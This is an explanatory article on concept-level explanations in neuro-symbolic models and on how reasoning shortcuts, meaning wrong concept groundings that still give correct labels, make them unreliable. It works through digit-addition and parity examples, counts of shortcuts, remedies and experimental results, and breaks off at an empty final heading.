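# Concept-level explanations from neuro-symbolic models and how reasoning shortcuts make them unreliable

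## How a neuro-symbolic model explains a decision through concepts

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit rules that people can write and read. In a typical neuro-symbolic model, a neural network reads an input, such as a photograph taken through a car's windscreen, and predicts a set of concepts, which are named, human-readable properties like "red light" or "pedestrian". Rules then derive the decision from these concepts. Since people can read both the concepts and the rules, they seem to explain the decision. For example, the car stopped because there was a red light and cars must stop at red lights. How reliable this explanation is depends on whether the network predicts "red light" in response to actual red lights, and a model can make the right decision even when its network does not.

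### A worked example

The standard small example is the addition of two handwritten digits. It comes from work on DeepProbLog, a programming language introduced in *DeepProbLog* (2018) and developed further in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019). The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The concepts are the two digits, and the label, which is the final output the model has to get right, is their sum.

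The neural network that maps images to digits is the concept extractor. The inference layer derives the sum from these digits using prior knowledge, the rules that the designer supplies in advance. Here the prior knowledge is a single line of code: the answer is N if the first image shows a digit X, the second shows a digit Y, and X + Y = N.

A concept extractor rarely commits itself to one reading. It outputs probabilities. Suppose it gives the first image a 0.9 chance of being a 3 and a 0.1 chance of being an 8, and gives the second image a 0.8 chance of being a 5 and a 0.2 chance of being a 6. If the two readings are independent, the probability of each pair is a product:

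| First digit | Second digit | Probability of the pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 13 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 14 |

The model answers 8, with probability 0.72. In this example each sum arises from only one pair, but that is an accident of the numbers. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, from (0, 9) to (9, 0), and if the extractor had spread its probability over several of them, the inference layer would have added their shares together. Written generally, with x for the input, y for a label and c for a concept vector (one complete assignment of values to all the concepts), the rule is

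p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x), with the sum running over all concept vectors c.

The concept extractor provides p(c | x), and the rules provide p(y | c). Every pair of digits has exactly one sum, so p(y | c) is 1 when the digits in c add up to y and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore reduces to adding up the probabilities of all concept vectors consistent with y. When the rules allow several labels for the same concepts, the inference layer divides the probability among them.

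Training raises the probability of the correct label. As Manhaeve and colleagues note, the digit network is never trained on individual digit labels, because the training data contain only pairs of images with their sums. Much of the method's appeal is that the network learns to recognise digits anyway and can then be used to add multi-digit numbers without further training. But a sum gives little evidence about the two digits. Suppose the correct sum for the pair above is 9, to which the model assigns a probability of only 0.18. Training can raise that probability by moving the second reading from 5 towards 6 or the first from 3 towards 4, and the label alone does not determine which reading was wrong.

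### Four ways of using the rules

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, describes four designs whose concepts researchers have examined most closely. All four give the same answer as ordinary logic when the extractor is certain of its concepts. They differ in how they handle uncertain concepts and in whether the final output has to obey the rules.

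DeepProbLog makes the rules a permanent layer of the model. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts hold with stated probabilities, by using a neural network to supply those probabilities. The layer computes the formula above during and after training. A label that contradicts the rules gets a probability of exactly zero, so the output always obeys them. The sum in the formula takes a lot of computation, because even twenty yes-or-no concepts make about a million concept vectors. DeepProbLog reduces this work by compiling the rules into a circuit that reuses shared parts of the calculation.

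The Semantic Loss uses the rules as a penalty during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define it, up to a constant factor, as the negative logarithm of the probability that a random draw from the network's predictions satisfies the rules. In the digit example, that probability is 0.72 if the correct sum is 8, for a penalty of about 0.33, and 0.18 if the correct sum is 9, for a penalty of about 1.71. Training minimises the ordinary prediction error plus this penalty multiplied by a weight. With 100 labelled digit images, many unlabelled ones and the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class, Xu and colleagues raised a plain network's accuracy from 78.46 to 98.38 percent. After training, the network no longer uses the rules and predicts the concepts and label directly. It can then output the digits 3 and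 5 alongside the sum 9, so the Semantic Loss does not guarantee that predictions on new inputs satisfy the rules.

*Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that "and" and "or" become arithmetic that a network can train through. If "and" is multiplication, the statement "the first digit is 3 and the second is 5" holds to degree 0.72, the same as the probability calculated earlier. Degrees of truth don't always match probabilities, however. "The first digit is 3, and the first digit is 3" is equivalent to "the first digit is 3", but multiplication gives it 0.81 instead of 0.9. Assigning different values to logically equivalent rules is a known weakness of the approach. To make a prediction, the model takes the most probable concept vector and picks the label that best satisfies the rules. Marconato and colleagues give two accounts of whether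 the output always follows the rules. In one passage they place Logic Tensor Networks between the other designs, because the output may break the rules if the most likely concepts already do. In another they count them among the models whose output is always consistent.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2019) presented Abductive Learning in *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning*. It runs the rules backwards during training, from the label to the concepts. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes the cycle step by step. Suppose the extractor's best guess for the two images is (3, 5), which gives 8, but the recorded sum is 9. The reasoning module lists every pair that adds up to 9, selects the one closest to the extractor's prediction, and retrains the extractor on that pair as if it were a human annotation. Here it would probably select (3, 6), because the extractor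 already gave the 6 some weight. If the images actually show a badly written 4 and a 5, the retraining teaches the extractor two errors, which later rounds can reinforce. Which candidate training settles on when several fit the label is still an open question, and *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) studies it. Once trained, the model predicts concepts and applies the rules to them to derive the label, so its output obeys the rules.

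Obeying the rules guarantees only that the answer follows from the extracted concepts, not that it is correct. If the extractor reads a 3 as a 4 and reads a 5 correctly, the model adds 4 + 5 and answers 9 instead of 8.

Concept bottleneck models are closely related to these designs. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a model that first predicts human-specified concepts and then uses only those predictions to reach its final output. The step from concepts to label is usually a learned linear layer, whereas a neuro-symbolic model typically applies given rules. Concept bottleneck models normally need concept supervision, meaning training examples that people have annotated with concepts as well as labels. Even with this supervision, their concept predictions can carry information about the label that the concepts' names do not convey, a fault known as leakage.

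### What a concept-level explanation contains

The explanation for the answer 8 starts with the concept values, which are 3 for the first digit and 5 for the second. It then gives the rule steps that lead from those values to the label, in this case one addition. A fuller explanation also traces each concept back to the input, for instance by marking the pixels that led the extractor to classify the first digit as a 3.

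Several techniques do this tracing. Gradient-based methods measure how strongly a concept's score reacts to small changes in each pixel. Formal methods search for a set of pixels that is enough to guarantee the network's reading of the concept, whatever the remaining pixels look like. Formal methods need a lot of computation on large networks, and *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) proposes a hierarchical approach to limit it. This approach first explains the symbolic decision to find which concepts it depended on, then explains the network's output for those concepts. This helps because the neural part of a neuro-symbolic system does less than a network that handles the whole task.

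People had good reasons to expect such explanations to make a model's reasoning transparent. Many explanation methods for neural networks are post hoc, meaning that they construct an account of an opaque model's decision afterwards, with no assurance that the account matches the computation. In a model with an explicit inference layer, by contrast, the concepts and rules in the explanation are the ones that produced the output. The explanations also use terms that the people affected already know, and people can act on them. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that a user who finds a wrong symbol in the trace can correct it, improve that prediction, and perhaps fine-tune the model so that it does not repeat the mistake.

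Among the four designs, this argument is weaker for a model trained with the Semantic Loss, because such a model applies no rules when it makes a prediction. Listing "3, 5, and 3 + 5 = 8" as its reasons describes a calculation that the rules would allow, but the network may have reached 8 in another way. Marra and colleagues therefore see an advantage in keeping the symbolic component explicit, since the reasoning can then be inspected when the model is in use.

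Researchers have tested this expectation much less often than they have stated it. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker searched more than 10,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2021 and 2022 for neuro-symbolic work aimed at trustworthiness. They found 54 papers, all but two of which concerned interpretability. Most of the papers they classified by type offered explanations built into the model's design, but how well the explanations matched the actual decision-making was "not often actually assessed". They name five papers that included user studies, and they found no standard measure for comparing methods. Their sample depends on keyword searches and is weak evidence about work since 2022, but it covers the period when the claim of built-in transparency took hold. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), a larger survey of 191 studies, also advises caution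 about explainability, even where the logic is perfectly readable.

The lack of testing matters more because explanations affect people whether or not they are sound. Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite research suggesting that even explanations that are not particularly useful can make people more likely to accept an AI system and to rely on it too much.

### Faithful explanations and misleading names

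A concept-level explanation can be correct in two senses. It is faithful to the symbolic computation if it lists the symbols and rules that the model used. It is correctly grounded if its symbols are correctly linked to what they stand for in the input. For example, "digit 3" should appear in the explanation when the image shows a 3, and not otherwise.

Explanations from models with an explicit inference layer are faithful almost by construction, but the inference layer cannot ensure that the symbols are grounded correctly. For example, an extractor's symbol "digit 3" might fire on images of 4s. When the model reports that it used "digit 3", the report is true, since that symbol did enter the addition, but a reader will form a false belief about the image. Marra and colleagues make the same distinction: such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the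 network produced its symbols. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) explicitly makes interpretability depend on grounding. People can understand an explanation in terms of the learned concepts if they understand the true concepts and the learned ones match them.

The difficulty is older than neuro-symbolic models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything apart from the meanings people read into them. A computer manipulates symbols by rules based on their shape, and it would go through the same steps if every symbol had a different name. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more characters and never to what they stand for. Adding entries does not help, because something outside the dictionary has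 to connect at least some of the characters to the world.

Harnad's proposal was itself a hybrid of the neural and the symbolic, and it relied on a distinction between discriminating and identifying. Discriminating means judging whether two inputs are the same or different, and how different they are. Identifying means assigning an input to a category and naming that category. Someone can tell two horses apart, or a horse from a donkey, without knowing what either animal is called. Identification also requires features that reliably separate members of the category from everything they might be confused with, and a name attached to those features. Once a few elementary names are grounded in this way, they can be used to define others. A person who can identify horses and stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes". But if "horse" has become attached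 to donkeys, the same description will pick out striped donkeys.

Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the elementary names from sensory input paired with feedback indicating those names. The digit network's feedback contains only sums, not the names of the digits. The network may learn to distinguish all ten digits without error, but only the sums provide evidence about which of its ten outputs should be called "3".

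Harnad added a caveat that limits the comparison. Strictly speaking, he wrote, symbol grounding is a problem for models of the mind, and AI in general can ignore it wherever symbols alone perform as well as people want. This seems right for a model that only has to add, because the names of the intermediate symbols make no difference if every sum is correct. The names do matter when the symbols are used to explain a decision, because the reader will take them at face value. The question about grounding in neuro-symbolic models is also narrower than Harnad's, since it concerns whether a symbol picks out the right things in the input and leaves open whether the machine understands anything.

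### Why the concepts go unchecked

Developers could address this by annotating the concepts and training the extractor on them directly, but they usually don't, mainly because annotation is expensive. In a driving dataset, each image needs only one label for the decision but a separate annotation for every concept in the rules. Requiring full concept supervision would also remove part of the appeal of neuro-symbolic models, since, as Marra and colleagues observe, learning without such annotations is one of their selling points. Even checking a trained extractor takes similar labour, because someone has to go through inputs and record what they show.

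Many researchers also assumed that they could do without annotations because the rules would ensure that the concepts had their intended meanings. Marconato and colleagues described this in 2023 as the general consensus. Their 2026 overview traces part of the confusion to ordinary logic programming, where a symbol means what the programmer intends and everyone is used to names that match meanings. In a neuro-symbolic model, the programmer chooses the symbol's name, but training determines what the symbol responds to, and training rewards correct labels. Rules exclude many wrong groundings, but not necessarily all of them. For example, if the only requirement is that the first two digits in a row of three images add up to the third, an extractor that reads every image as 0 satisfies it.

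A reasoning shortcut is a wrong grounding of the concepts that still gives correct labels on the training data under the given rules. Label accuracy on that data therefore does not reveal the error, and further training on the same kind of data provides no signal to correct it.

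## Adding handwritten digits: correct sums from misread digits

Digit addition is a small enough problem that we can work out by hand which wrong groundings fit the training data. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues use a training set of two examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A single network classifies each image separately and assigns the same value, from 0 to 9, to all images of the same digit. This assignment is called a concept remapping, or a "reading" for short, and is a function from the true concept values to the values the model predicts.

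The values for 4 and 5 have to add up to 9, which ten pairs do. The values for 3 and 2 have to add up to 5, which six pairs do. The two sums have no digit in common, so every choice for one goes with every choice for the other. That makes 10 × 6 = 60 readings that fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is the intended one. Here is one of the other 59:

| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
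|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong reading | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A model with the wrong reading computes 3 + 6 = 9 for the first example and 1 + 4 = 5 for the second. Its explanation for the 9 is that the first digit is a 3, the second is a 6, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer and the arithmetic are correct, but both statements about the images are false.

Two more training examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, remove the ambiguity. Both images in 5 + 5 = 10 show the same digit, so they get the same value, which must be 5. Then the 4 must be read as 4 because 4 + 5 = 9, the 3 as 3 because 5 + 3 = 8, and the 2 as 2 because 3 + 2 = 5. The standard benchmark removes ambiguity in the same way, since its training set contains all pairs of digits, including each digit paired with itself. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*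 (2026) describes the benchmark as provably free of reasoning shortcuts, which holds for a network that reads the images one at a time.

### Adding products to the sums

A developer who can't collect more pairs might add a second task on the same images. In multi-task training, several sets of rules share one concept extractor, and a reading fits the training data only if it gives the correct label under every set. According to the overview, if the two original examples also come with their products, 20 and 6, the intended reading is the only one that gets both the sums and the products right.

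This is a mistake. The only two numbers with sum 9 and product 20 are 4 and 5, but nothing in the labels determines which image shows which. The same goes for 2 and 3, so four readings remain:

| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 and 5 swapped | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 swapped | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Both swapped | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Addition and multiplication both ignore the order of the numbers, so the products cannot rule out a swap that the sums allow. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries. When the constraints fall into groups that share no digits, the digits within each group can be swapped without affecting the other group. Here, adding one example that connects the groups, 5 + 3 = 8, to the training set rules out the three wrong readings,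 because they give 7, 7 and 6.

The overview presents products as a better second task than comparison, which asks whether the first digit is greater than the second. Without the products, the comparison leaves more readings, 15 of the original 60. One of them reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. But the comparison adds information about order, which the products lack. Sums, products and comparisons together leave only the intended reading.

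### MNIST-EvenOdd: training on 16 of 100 pairs

Real training sets often omit combinations. Marconato and colleagues (2023) studied the effect using MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of digit addition whose training set has 6,720 examples but only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. The even digits appear in 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd digits in 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, each in both orders, and no pair mixes even and odd digits. One shared network reads each digit separately.

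Each sum of even digits combines 0, 2 or 4 with 6 or 8. These sums stay correct if the network reads 0, 2 and 4 too high by some amount and 6 and 8 too low by the same amount. Because every reading must be between 0 and 9, that amount can be any whole number from 0 to 5. The odd digits work the same way, with 1 and 3 read too high and 5, 7 and 9 too low, again by 0 to 5. So 6 × 6 = 36 readings of the digits fit the sums, and 35 of them are wrong. Marconato and colleagues put the total at 49, but their equations have only 36 solutions.

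Any shift above zero changes every digit in its half, so a model that shifts both halves misreads all ten digits but still gets every training sum right.

Something close to this happened in the experiments. The study scored labels (the sums) and concepts (the digits) with the F1-score, which combines, for each class, the share of the model's predictions that are correct and the share of true cases it finds. Scores are averages over classes and ten runs, and 100 is perfect. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums, the Semantic Loss 99.3 and Logic Tensor Networks 98.1, but on the digits they scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. DeepProbLog's lower score on the sums means its typical run did not fit even the labels completely, so not all of its error is a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense.

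The researchers could tell that the models had misread digits because MNIST labels every digit. They withheld most of these labels during training, then used them to tabulate which value the model gave to each digit. In the runs with the best label scores, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three of the ten available values. Two of the 36 readings use only three values. One of these uses 2, 4 and 6, so a model that had learned it would explain the sum of a 4 and an 8 as 6 + 6 = 12.

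In theory, adding one mixed pair, such as 0 + 1, would repair the training set. A model that shifts its readings would compute this sum as 1 plus the two shifts, which matches the label 1 only if both shifts are zero. Developers who cannot add such a pair have to change the training in another way.

### How the remedies work

Researchers encountered misread concepts before they had a theory of them. The 2026 overview lists the first DeepProbLog paper, from 2018, among the early reports. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, note that most people regarded such errors as "learning artifacts". Some remedies date from this period. The 2023 study of MNIST-EvenOdd credits one, an entropy term that improved concept quality in DeepProbLog, to Manhaeve and colleagues.

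That entropy term rewards the model for using all the available values. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. The penalty is

1 − (1/k) Σ H(p(Cᵢ)),

where k is the number of concepts (two, in digit addition), p(Cᵢ) is the distribution of the i-th concept's predicted values across the data, and H is entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The penalty disappears only if the model predicts every value equally often. It therefore counts against a model that uses three digits for everything. It also counts slightly against the correct reading on MNIST-EvenOdd, because 0, 2, 5 and 7 appear in one sum each and the other digits in two.

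Reconstruction is another way to get a similar result. A second network, the decoder, redraws the input image from the predicted concepts, and training penalises poor copies. In the two-example training set, a model could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 and still get both sums right. But the decoder would then have to draw the value 4 sometimes as a 2 and sometimes as a 5, so its copies would be poor. The decoder also receives variables for handwriting style, such as slant, because the digit alone does not determine the image. The theoretical guarantee assumes that these variables carry no information about which digit the image shows. If they do, the decoder can redraw the digit without good concepts.

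Contrastive learning also discourages the model from merging different digits. The developer makes altered copies of each image, for instance by shifting or rotating it slightly, and trains the network to assign the same concepts to the copies and different concepts to other images. Contrastive learning needs no decoder and is easier to optimise than reconstruction, but no theorem guarantees that it removes shortcuts. The alterations must also preserve the digit, which rules out turning a 6 upside down, for example, because it becomes a 9.

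These three methods work against concept collapse, in which the model maps several true concepts to one predicted concept. They cannot detect a reading that gives each digit a distinct but wrong value, as the wrong reading in the first table does for its four digits. Of the 36 readings that fit MNIST-EvenOdd, exactly two keep all ten digits distinct. One is the intended reading, and the other swaps each digit with the one five away from it (0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9). A model with the swapped reading reads 4 + 8 = 12 as 9 + 3 = 12. Every training sum is still correct, a decoder can redraw every digit, and each value appears exactly as often as under the intended reading, so neither reconstruction nor entropy can favour one reading over the other.

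Smoothing addresses overconfidence by keeping the network from putting all its probability on one set of concepts, either through a temperature setting that flattens its outputs or through a penalty on strong activations. This rules out any reading that assigns each digit a single value with certainty, but a mixture of readings can still fit. For example, a model that gave a probability of one half to (3, 6) and one half to (4, 5) would be suitably uncertain and would always answer 9, but it would not have identified the digits. A network that classifies the two images independently cannot express that mixture. It would also have to give a probability of one quarter each to (3, 5) and (4, 6), whose sums are 8 and 10, so smoothing reduces its confidence in the correct sum.

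Of these remedies, only concept supervision gives the model information about names. For each annotated image, training adds the penalty −log p(C = g | x), which is large when the network gives the true concept value g a low probability. The number of annotations needed depends on the architecture. In their short 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues calculate that for an extractor without architectural restrictions, the annotation needed to exclude every shortcut grows in proportion to the number of possible concept combinations. Such an extractor can fit the annotated combinations and still misread the rest. When one network reads each digit separately, what it learns from a labelled 4 applies to every pair that contains a 4.

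MNIST-EvenOdd should therefore need very little annotation. If the model assigns 4 its correct value, the shift of the even digits must be zero, so the other four even digits are also correct. A correct value for 9 does the same for the odd digits. Marconato and colleagues supervised only those two digits.

### Results of the remedies, alone and combined

The 2023 study tested reconstruction, the entropy term and concept supervision in every combination. Each cell gives the F1-score for the sums, followed by the F1-score for the digits:

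| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept supervision | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and supervision | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
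| Entropy and supervision | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Marconato and colleagues treat a concept score below 95 as a rough sign of a shortcut. By that standard, every remedy fails when used alone. Reconstruction lowered the scores for sums in DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks and did not improve the scores for digits. The entropy term raised DeepProbLog's score for sums by 13 points but left its score for digits at 0.1, so anyone checking only the sums would have seen a clear improvement. With the entropy term, Logic Tensor Networks read about half the digits correctly, but their score for sums fell.

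The failure of concept supervision is more surprising, because two labelled digits are enough in theory. In the best runs with supervision alone, DeepProbLog misread even the 4s and 9s for which it had annotations, and Logic Tensor Networks again used only three values. The theory applies to models that satisfy all their training objectives perfectly, and these models did not. Part of the cause is how the researchers set the strength of each remedy. As is usual in the field, they first chose the settings that scored best on validation sums, and only then considered the remedy's own penalty. Supervision interfered with learning the sums in Logic Tensor Networks, so it received a weight of only 0.01. A developer with few concept annotations would probably tune the model in the same way.

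The structure of the sums probably contributes too. Every digit appears in at least one training sum, so a model that corrects only its reading of 4 gets 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 wrong until it also changes its readings of 6 and 8. Once a model has learned a wrong reading, a weak training signal on one digit may not be enough to correct it.

This would help to explain why entropy and supervision work so much better together. The entropy term discourages the collapsed readings, and the annotations for 4 and 9 rule out the swap that entropy cannot detect. Combining them brought Logic Tensor Networks to 98.6 and DeepProbLog to an average of 88.0. Some DeepProbLog runs recovered every digit, but the one with the best sums still misread the 7s. Adding reconstruction raised DeepProbLog's average to 96.2.

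The Semantic Loss gave some of the least dependable explanations. Its digit scores never rose above 61.5, and they were lower with all three remedies than with reconstruction and supervision alone. In this experiment, a separate small network produced the sum from the extractor's raw scores. That network can learn to turn almost any consistent internal code into the right sum, so training on sums does less to make the extractor identify the digits correctly. This flexibility also explains why the label scores, the most dependable of any design, stayed above 99 whatever the researchers added.

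### MNIST-AddMul: a second task that does work

The same study tested multi-task training on MNIST-AddMul. The images show three pairs of digits, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), and the model has to predict their sums, their products or both.

The sums alone allow one shortcut, which reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. It gives 1 + 0 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 4 = 4, all correct. The products alone are 0, 0 and 3. They force 0 to be a 0, but they allow 1 and 3 to trade places, and they place no restriction on 2, which appears only in a product with 0. With values from 0 to 9, that makes 20 readings. (The paper's figure of eight gives 2 only four possible values.)

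| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Sums and products | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

The cells again show labels first and digits second. The Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks have respectable scores in the middle row, but in their best runs they never read a 2 correctly, an error the arithmetic allows. Such a model might explain a product of 0 as 0 × 7 when the image shows a 0 and a 2. An average over concepts can therefore look good even when one of the concepts is meaningless. DeepProbLog did worse and recognised only the 0s.

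Training on both tasks raised the digit scores above 98 for all three designs, without any digit annotations. The shortcut for sums fails on products because it turns 0 × 2 into 1 × 1. Once the products establish that 0 is read as 0, the sums determine 1 and 2, and the value of 1 then determines 3. Products work here but not in the two-example case because these pairs share digits. The digit 0 appears with both 1 and 2, and 1 also appears with 3. The two-example case pairs 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, so the pairs have no digit in common. A developer therefore has to collect a second set of labels and check that the proposed second task rules out shortcuts for the digit combinations in the data.

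### Later results with a few labelled digits

More recent work on MNIST-EvenOdd has mostly tried to use a small number of annotations more effectively. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) illustrates reasoning shortcuts with a network that reads every pair adding up to 10 as (8, 2). Only a network that sees both images together could do this, because one that reads them separately would have to read a 2 as an 8 in (2, 8) and as a 2 in (8, 2). The paper proposes giving the network one labelled image of each digit to compare new images with.

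*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tests ten labelled images, one per digit, as prototypes, which are reference examples to which the model ties each concept. With these prototypes, the accuracy of Logic Tensor Networks on individual digits rose from 13 to 95 percent, and concept collapse fell from 80 percent to zero. Mathematically, labels for one even and one odd digit are enough to rule out the shifts, but the 2023 experiments had shown that models often fail to use them. Labelling all ten digits still takes little work compared with annotating thousands of training pairs.

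## The parity task: how many wrong readings fit, and when none do

A training set can contain every possible combination of concepts and still leave shortcuts, as the parity task shows. The shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd, by contrast, appear to come from missing data, because the dataset omits 84 of the 100 digit pairs and adding just one would in theory repair it. In the parity task, the input is a row of bits, and the label is 1 if the row contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. With two bits, the label records whether the bits differ (XOR). Only four combinations exist, so a complete dataset is easy to collect, and the rule is exact. But (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same label, and so do (0, 0) and (1, 1), however many examples a developer collects.

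### Counting the readings that fit

In digit addition, a reading assigned one value to each digit. An extractor that processes the whole input at once can read the same bit differently depending on its neighbour. In general, a concept remapping is therefore a function α that maps the whole true concept vector g to the whole vector the model predicts, α(g). The intended remapping is the identity, α(g) = g.

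Write β(c) for the label that the rules derive from a concept vector c. In the formal definition that Marconato and colleagues give in their 2026 overview, α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity, if the extractor is able to represent it, and if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The equation has to hold only for vectors that occur in training, but α can differ from the identity on any vector. So a model also has a shortcut if it reads all its training images correctly but would misread an unseen combination.

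The counting theorem, which Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023, turns this definition into a number. Let A be the set of remappings that the extractor can represent and S the set of concept vectors in the training data. Then

number of shortcuts = Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in S} − 1, with the sum running over all α in A.

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, so the sum counts the remappings that fit. The final −1 removes the identity, which always fits when the rules are correct. Any result above zero means that a model can fit the labels perfectly with wrong concepts. (The overview puts the threshold at "greater than 1", apparently a leftover from the 2023 formula, which included the identity in the count.)

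With two bits and an unrestricted extractor, A contains 4⁴ = 256 remappings, because each of the four vectors can go to any of the four. To fit the data, a remapping has to keep every vector's label:

| True bits | Label | Readings with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |

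That makes 2² × 2² = 16 remappings that fit, 15 of which are shortcuts. One shortcut always reads the first bit as 0 and sets the second bit to the answer, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (1, 1) becomes (0, 0). Another flips both bits. If the image shows a 0 and a 1, a model that flips both would give the explanation that the first bit is 1, the second is 0, and they differ. The label and the comparison are correct, but both bits are wrong.

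The same reasoning works for any task with complete data and an unrestricted extractor. If M concept vectors share a label, each can be mapped to any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. Multiplying these numbers over all labels gives the total. With three bits, four vectors have each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings fit. For digit addition with all 100 pairs, the total is about 5 × 10⁷⁸.

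These numbers fall sharply when the extractor reads one bit at a time. From a single bit, it can only report the bit correctly, flip it, always report 0 or always report 1. A constant report never fits, because changing that bit in the image changes the parity but not the model's answer. With two bits, flipping only one would reverse every label, so the model must either read both correctly or flip both, and flipping both is the only remaining shortcut.

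With three bits, shortcuts exist only if each bit has its own reader. A shared reader that flips bits flips all three, which changes the parity and makes every predicted label wrong. The 2023 paper shows that two training examples are enough to rule out shortcuts for a shared reader. The label 0 for (0, 0, 0) forces it to read 0 as 0, and the label 1 for (0, 0, 1) then forces it to read 1 as 1. With separate readers, any two can flip their bits while the third reads correctly, which gives three shortcuts, one for each pair.

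| Shortcuts with complete data | Unrestricted extractor | A separate reader for each bit | One shared reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Three bits | 65,535 | 3 | 0 |
| Four bits | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 7 | 1 |

The last column alternates as the row gets longer, because flipping every bit preserves the parity only when the number of bits is even.

### The four causes

Marconato and colleagues (2023) trace shortcuts to four parts of this calculation: the rules, the concept combinations in the training data, the training objective, and the remappings the extractor can represent.

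The formula depends on the rules through β. The overview compares two rules for a pair of yes-or-no concepts. Under y = 2C₁ + C₂, the four concept vectors have four different labels, so the label determines the concepts and no shortcut exists. Under "C₁ or C₂", three vectors share the label 1, so the formula gives 3³ = 27 remappings that fit, 26 of them wrong.

The number of fitting remappings depends on the training data through S. If (1, 1) never occurs in the two-bit task, an unrestricted extractor can map it to any of the four vectors, and the number rises from 16 to 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32. Three of the 31 shortcuts assign the correct concepts to every training image and are wrong only on (1, 1), so checking the concepts on the whole training set would not reveal them.

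The condition inside the braces comes from the training objective. So far it has involved only the labels, but a developer can add to it. Reconstruction, for instance, requires different concept vectors to get different readings. This cuts the number of fitting remappings from 16 to 2! × 2! = 4 for two bits, and from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576 for three. The extractor's architecture determines A, and restricting A has by far the largest effect in the parity task.

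Shortcuts can remain even when some of these factors are favourable. MNIST-EvenOdd used a shared reader, but its training pairs still left 35 shortcuts. Two-bit parity with a shared reader has complete data but still has one shortcut. Adding reconstruction would not remove it, because flipping both bits keeps all four vectors distinct. The developer has to tell the model which bit is which, and a single image labelled "1" would be enough.

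### What trained models learned from complete data

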